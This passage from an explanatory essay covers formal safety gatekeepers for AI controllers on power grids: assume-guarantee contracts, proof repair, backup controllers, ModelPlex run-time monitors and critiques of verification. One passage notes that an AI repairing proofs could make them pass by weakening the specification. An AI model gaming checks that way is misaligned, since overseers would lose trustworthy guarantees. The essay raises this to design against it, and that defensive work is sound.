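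*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, April 2025) announced that nine teams would work on applications. One Oxford project, SAGEflex, deals with the millions of electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries that Britain expects to connect to its grid. A central computer would struggle to dispatch them all, so the researchers train many AI controllers to coordinate with one another. They say grid operators have not adopted this method because it lacks safety guarantees.

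PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* lists two main outputs. The first, GradMAP, is a method for training controllers for large numbers of devices while accounting for network limits and uncertainty. The second is a demonstration that AI data centres could help steady the grid's frequency by limiting their processors' power use in real time.

Both are control methods, which a gatekeeper would have to check. The project also aims to produce test problems and a software platform that could support a gatekeeper, but its listed outputs don't include a working gatekeeper or a grid model kept current through real changes. The data-centre method would add to the work of keeping a grid model current, because a site that cuts its demand when frequency falls behaves differently from one that doesn't. Planners would need to know when an owner switched the method on.

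Dalrymple's original criteria suggest which grid tasks would make the best first applications. He wanted problems that were hard because they had many interacting parts, and he ruled out those where the main difficulty was getting detailed measurements. Scheduling batteries over well-metered lines could qualify, but predicting which solar plants will disconnect during a fault probably would not, because NERC often found that the plants' recorded settings were wrong.

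### A contract for one battery

A proof can remain valid after a change if it relies only on facts that stay true. Engineers can arrange this by giving each part of a system an assume-guarantee contract, which states what the part will do (the guarantee) as long as its surroundings meet certain conditions (the assumption). Dalrymple's proposed certificates have a similar form, stating that if a condition is true of one part of the system now, the probability of a particular outcome later lies within a given range.

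Suppose a battery can charge or discharge at up to 20 MW. Its contract says that while the local voltage is between 90 and 110 per cent of nominal, its output will change by at most 10 MW per minute. Two proofs use facts about the battery:

- **The balance proof** shows that other plants, which can change their output by 12 MW per minute, will always keep up with the battery. It cites the 10 MW limit.
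- **The line proof** shows that the battery can't overload a line with 25 MW to spare. It cites only the battery's 20 MW maximum.

A replacement with assumption A′ and guarantee G′ leaves every proof standing if

A implies A′, and G′ implies G

The new battery must work under at least the same conditions as the old one and provide guarantees at least as strong. The replacements below all keep the 20 MW maximum over the original voltage range.

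| Replacement battery | Balance proof | Line proof |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10 MW per minute, same voltage range | Stands | Stands |
| At most 8 MW per minute, same voltage range | Stands | Stands |
| At most 10 MW per minute, but only at 95 to 105 per cent voltage | Reopens, unless another proof keeps the voltage in that range | Stands |
| Up to 15 MW per minute, same voltage range | Reopens | Stands |

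A reopened proof may still succeed. If the faster battery swings from full charging to full discharging, it adds 40 MW in 2 minutes 40 seconds. The other plants can cut 32 MW in that time, which leaves a surplus of 8 MW. Engineers can write a new proof if the specification allows a brief surplus of 10 MW, but if it allows only 5 MW, they have to slow the battery down or find faster plants.

Contracts can seem circular when the battery's guarantee depends on the voltage and the voltage depends on the battery. Engineers avoid circular reasoning by showing that if every contract has held so far, every part will meet its guarantee at the next step. If all the assumptions are also true at the start, the guarantees hold at every later step.

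Adding equipment is harder than replacing it. Two batteries that can each change their output by up to 10 MW per minute can together change it by 20 MW per minute, so the balance proof must be rechecked when a second battery is added, even if its contract is identical to the first's. A contract can also omit a behaviour that matters. A new inverter might respect the per-minute limit but oscillate several times a second. If no proof covers such oscillations, installing the inverter won't trigger a recheck and the gatekeeper won't detect the danger.

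The guarantee is also a claim about physical equipment. A firmware update that raises a battery's ramp rate from 10 to 15 MW per minute breaks the contract, even though the gatekeeper's files haven't changed. Engineers at least know from the contract what to measure, and they can observe the ramp rate in daily operation, without waiting for a severe fault.

### Repairing a proof

When a change does reopen a proof, engineers may be able to keep most of it. Suppose the specification requires a substation's voltage to stay within 5 percentage points of nominal. In a simplified model, the controls remove a fifth of any deviation during each five-minute step, and disturbances then shift the voltage by up to 0.8 points. If the deviation is x now, it will be at most

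0.8x + 0.8

at the end of the step. A deviation of 4 points or less can therefore never grow beyond 4, because 0.8 × 4 + 0.8 = 4. The number 4 serves as a small certificate. Finding it took some thought, but anyone can check it with one line of arithmetic.

Now a new factory raises the largest disturbance to 0.9 points. The old certificate fails because 0.8 × 4 + 0.9 = 4.1, which is more than 4. Only the number in the proof has to change. Replacing 4 with 4.5 works because 0.8 × 4.5 + 0.9 = 4.5, which is still within the limit of 5.

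If the disturbance rises to 1.1 points instead, the smallest number that works is 5.5, which is outside the limit. No repair can succeed because the claim is now false: eleven disturbances of that size in the same direction would take the voltage just over 5 points from nominal. Someone has to change the equipment or the way the AI uses it.

Real proofs may have thousands of linked steps. After a change, the proof checker finds the steps that no longer work, and an AI can try to repair them, leaving the rest unchanged. The checker tests the result, so nobody has to trust the AI as long as the statement being proved stays the same. If the AI can edit that statement, it could make the proof succeed by weakening it. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) separates three questions about proofs of AI-written code: whether the verifier accepts the proof, whether the proof is tied to a meaningful specification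 at all, and whether that specification matches what the user wanted. An automatic test can help with the second question, but it would still accept a safety condition defined as "true" in every case.

A gatekeeper's operator should therefore let a repair program edit the proof but not the specification or the model. If the program can't repair the proof without changing either of those, it should send the counterexample to the engineers.

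### When the AI is retrained

The AI itself may change more often than the grid. Proofs about a neural network usually work by following ranges of possible values through its layers. Suppose the last layer of a battery controller calculates

discharge = 1.2a + 1.2b

and the proof has shown that a always lies between 0 and 10 and b between 0 and 5. The discharge can't exceed 18 MW, which is within the 20 MW limit. Engineers then retrain only the last layer, and the multipliers become 1.3 and 1.1. The ranges for a and b are still valid, so the new maximum is 13 + 5.5 = 18.5 MW, and the checker has to redo only this final sum. If retraining alters the first layer, the checker must recalculate every range that depends on it.

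In a large network, the ranges often become too wide to be useful. A verifier can then divide the possible inputs into smaller regions and prove the property for each one separately. After retraining, it can start with the old divisions and spend its time on the regions where the proof now fails. This saves the most work when the changes are small and may save none if the new network works quite differently.

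Ammann expects that some proofs about a neural network controlling a power grid may be too hard to write out directly. Her alternative is to train a second network as a certificate. This network acts as a Lyapunov function, which gives every state of the grid a number, like the height of a ball in a bowl. The verifier checks that the number falls at each step until the grid settles. After a change to the grid, engineers can first test whether the old certificate still works and use any counterexample to train a better one. Her reading list includes a 2026 paper by Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, two of the programme's theorists, on combining Lyapunov functions through assume-guarantee reasoning.

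### A backup that doesn't depend on the AI

A gatekeeper can avoid much of this work by proving the long-term safety of the backup controller instead of the AI. In the original voltage example, suppose it is the backup that removes a fifth of the deviation at each step. The backup can then keep the grid safe indefinitely, starting from any deviation of 4 points or less. If an action by the AI can move the voltage by at most 1.5 points, including disturbances, the gatekeeper can allow it whenever the deviation is 2.5 points or less, because the deviation will still be at most 4 points when the backup can take over at the next step.

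Engineers can then replace or retrain the AI without redoing the backup's proof, because the gatekeeper checks each action regardless of how the AI chose it. The proof still depends on the grid, so if the factory raises the disturbances to 0.9 points, the backup's safe limit of 4 no longer holds. The firmware reset on the rural battery could also disable the backup if both controllers relied on the same inverter.

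### Monitors derived from the verified model

The gatekeeper also has to know when to switch to the backup. Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer's ModelPlex produces a run-time monitor from the same model that engineers used in the proof. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes it as a way to transfer a proof about a model to the real system. The proof has the form

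A → [α\*]S

which means that if A is true at the start, S will be true however many times the system repeats the cycle α. One cycle includes a decision by the controller and the physical response. After each cycle, the monitor asks whether α could have led from the previous measurements to the new ones. ModelPlex turns that question into a formula a computer can evaluate during operation, and produces a proof that the formula is correct.

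In the voltage example, suppose the deviation was 3 points at the last reading. The model allows anything from 0.8 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.6 to 0.8 × 3 + 0.8 = 3.2 at the next one. A reading of 3.6 is well within the 5-point limit, but it shows that the model is wrong. The monitor can switch to the backup before the voltage becomes unsafe, as long as the backup still works under the real conditions. Running this check takes only a few arithmetic operations. Most of the work is in building and proving the model, and engineers have to regenerate the monitor whenever the model changes.

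Meter error makes the check less clear-cut. If each reading can be wrong by 0.1 points, a monitor that never raises a false alarm has to accept any new reading from 1.42 to 3.38. One that never misses a mismatch can accept only 1.78 to 3.02, so it will sometimes stop the AI when there is no mismatch. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems that engineers can only partly measure.

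ModelPlex can detect a violation of a fixed limit from a single reading, while the statistical monitor of Kurečka and colleagues needs many readings to detect a wrong probability. A grid gatekeeper could use both, but neither can reveal a faulty setting before a disturbance triggers it.

### Proofs are getting cheaper

AI has sharply reduced the labour needed to write formal proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such work used to take experts years; the proof of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 20 person-years.

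Claude started from fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs to try to make it crash. It turned these tests into specifications and proved that no input below a set size could cause a crash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives that size as 64 MB. The Russian technology site OpenNET (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines, including about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. That is about 33 lines of proof per instruction, far more than people could write for hundreds of programs. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

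In another example, from mathematics, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate results. In 2024, mathematicians had begun a multi-year effort to do the same.

If writing a new proof takes hours instead of years, engineers could prove a gatekeeper's whole specification again after each change, making methods for reusing old proofs less important. Reuse would still help a gatekeeper that has only seconds to approve an action.

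Claude's proofs covered programs for RISC-V, a type of processor with a relatively simple instruction set. The more widely used x86 design is notably harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about a whole program running on x86, which the team produced by combining AI with guidance from human experts. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and the choice of assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, but outages and accidents that engineers have traced to wrong settings and assumptions support their argument.

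### Has checking a model become cheaper too?

Engineers spent a year and a half modelling the 1996 outage in the western United States, and much of that was work with data and simulations, which AI can probably now speed up. Dalrymple's original plan included AI that would extract equipment data from spreadsheets and engineering drawings, suggest corrections to inconsistent records and update models from measurements. An AI could compare the documents for thousands of solar plants overnight and flag inconsistencies.

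But NERC's worksheets showed that owners' documents often match one another without matching the equipment, so someone has to read the real settings from the device. Inverters could report their firmware version and settings automatically, which would make a grid more like Alibaba's network, where engineers can read every router's configuration. Automatic reporting depends more on manufacturers, owners and regulators than on better AI.

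Evidence about rare events also takes time to collect. As with Waymo and road closures, engineers would need about 3,000 recorded faults without a misprediction to be confident that a model gets fewer than one in 1,000 wrong. At six useful recordings a year, one plant would take 500 years. A hundred identical plants could collect them in five years, but only if their settings also matched and the recordings were independent. Recordings of a single fault that affected many plants at once would not be independent. Deliberate tests can shorten the wait, but some could endanger the live grid.

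A gatekeeper's proof could soon be ready long before anyone can confirm the new battery model it relies on. The proof adds no evidence about the battery, but the operator will be tempted to treat it as permission to proceed.

### Can physical systems be modelled well enough?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that strong guarantees about AI in the physical world are out of reach in the near term. He says that proofs apply to symbols, that the models connecting those symbols to the world are rough approximations, and that engineers can't measure the world's starting state in enough detail. One of his examples is predicting whether a new virus would harm people, which he thinks would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, simulating one very simple cell for 20 minutes was at the limit of what researchers could do.

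He also cites the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to rule out certain internal faults in its code, but had no proof that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

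Supporters of guaranteed safe AI reply that a model can be safe to use without being exact. It doesn't have to predict an exact temperature, for example, if it correctly predicts that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees. Such a model, which they call a sound overapproximation, doesn't need complete data on the starting state. To show that a virus can't infect people, they would check whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, without simulating the whole body. That test would also reject some useful gene therapies. If the model is wrong, a monitor can hand control to a backup. Supporters don't propose the method for chatbots, but they consider electricity grids a good application because engineers understand the physics.

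Experience with networks and grids gives each side some support. Dickson's biological examples are weak evidence about a power grid, because people built the grid from parts with known designs. Alibaba's engineers turned a poor model of their network into an accurate one. So an organisation can model a large, changing system accurately if it can read the system's settings and see its mistakes quickly.

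On most grids it can't yet do either, and Dickson's point about missing data is strong there. A cautious model can make up for missing data, but it makes the gatekeeper more restrictive. Suppose a region has twelve solar plants of 100 MW each, and nobody knows which of them might disconnect during a fault. A sound model has to assume that all twelve could, so the gatekeeper must hold 1,200 MW in reserve. If engineers verify that nine will stay connected, it needs only 300 MW. The gatekeeper has to refuse more when engineers leave more unknown, and it would have to refuse everything if the model allowed every conceivable failure.

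The table-tennis robot that supporters give as an example also shows the limit of their argument. Engineers at Google DeepMind simulated the soft rubber of its bat with three extra springs, and the robot won 13 of its 29 matches against people. But this approximation had no proven bound on its error. That is acceptable in a game, where a bad prediction loses a point, but a gatekeeper would need such a bound to claim that the chance of a voltage violation is below one in 10,000.

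Dickson also argues that a person who receives a proof cannot easily tell whether it describes the machine in front of them. Supporters suggest cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware. Signed reports from the rural battery's inverter could reveal the firmware reset within minutes, but a signature would not have revealed the four extra wires at Waterloo or the looser fit of the tubes in San Onofre's Unit 3. Dickson concludes that proofs about physical systems need continual inspections, and these cases support him. Ammann lists the problem among the programme's open challenges.

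Dickson's prediction about AI has held up less well. He accepted that AI would help with proofs but expected it to give major support to modelling only once it was far more capable than people, if ever. AI already helps to write formal models of software. Tolmach and Klaus describe how an Anthropic engineer had Claude formalise one of the company's programs, which led to 16 sets of fixes. The prediction is still largely untested for physical infrastructure, where the shortage of field data would slow even a very capable AI.

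The programme's new direction avoids much of the dispute, because the critics already support verified software. Dickson recommends it for systems that run power plants and water treatment. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to build verified software, though not as a substitute for other AI safety work. Success in cybersecurity would therefore not show whether a gatekeeper's model of a grid can stay accurate.

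Ammann leaves open the possibility of another call for applications in 2027. A grid project could study the question by running a gatekeeper beside a real control room for a year, without letting its decisions take effect. Engineers would inspect a random sample of equipment each month for unreported changes and count how many of the gatekeeper's approvals had relied on an outdated setting.
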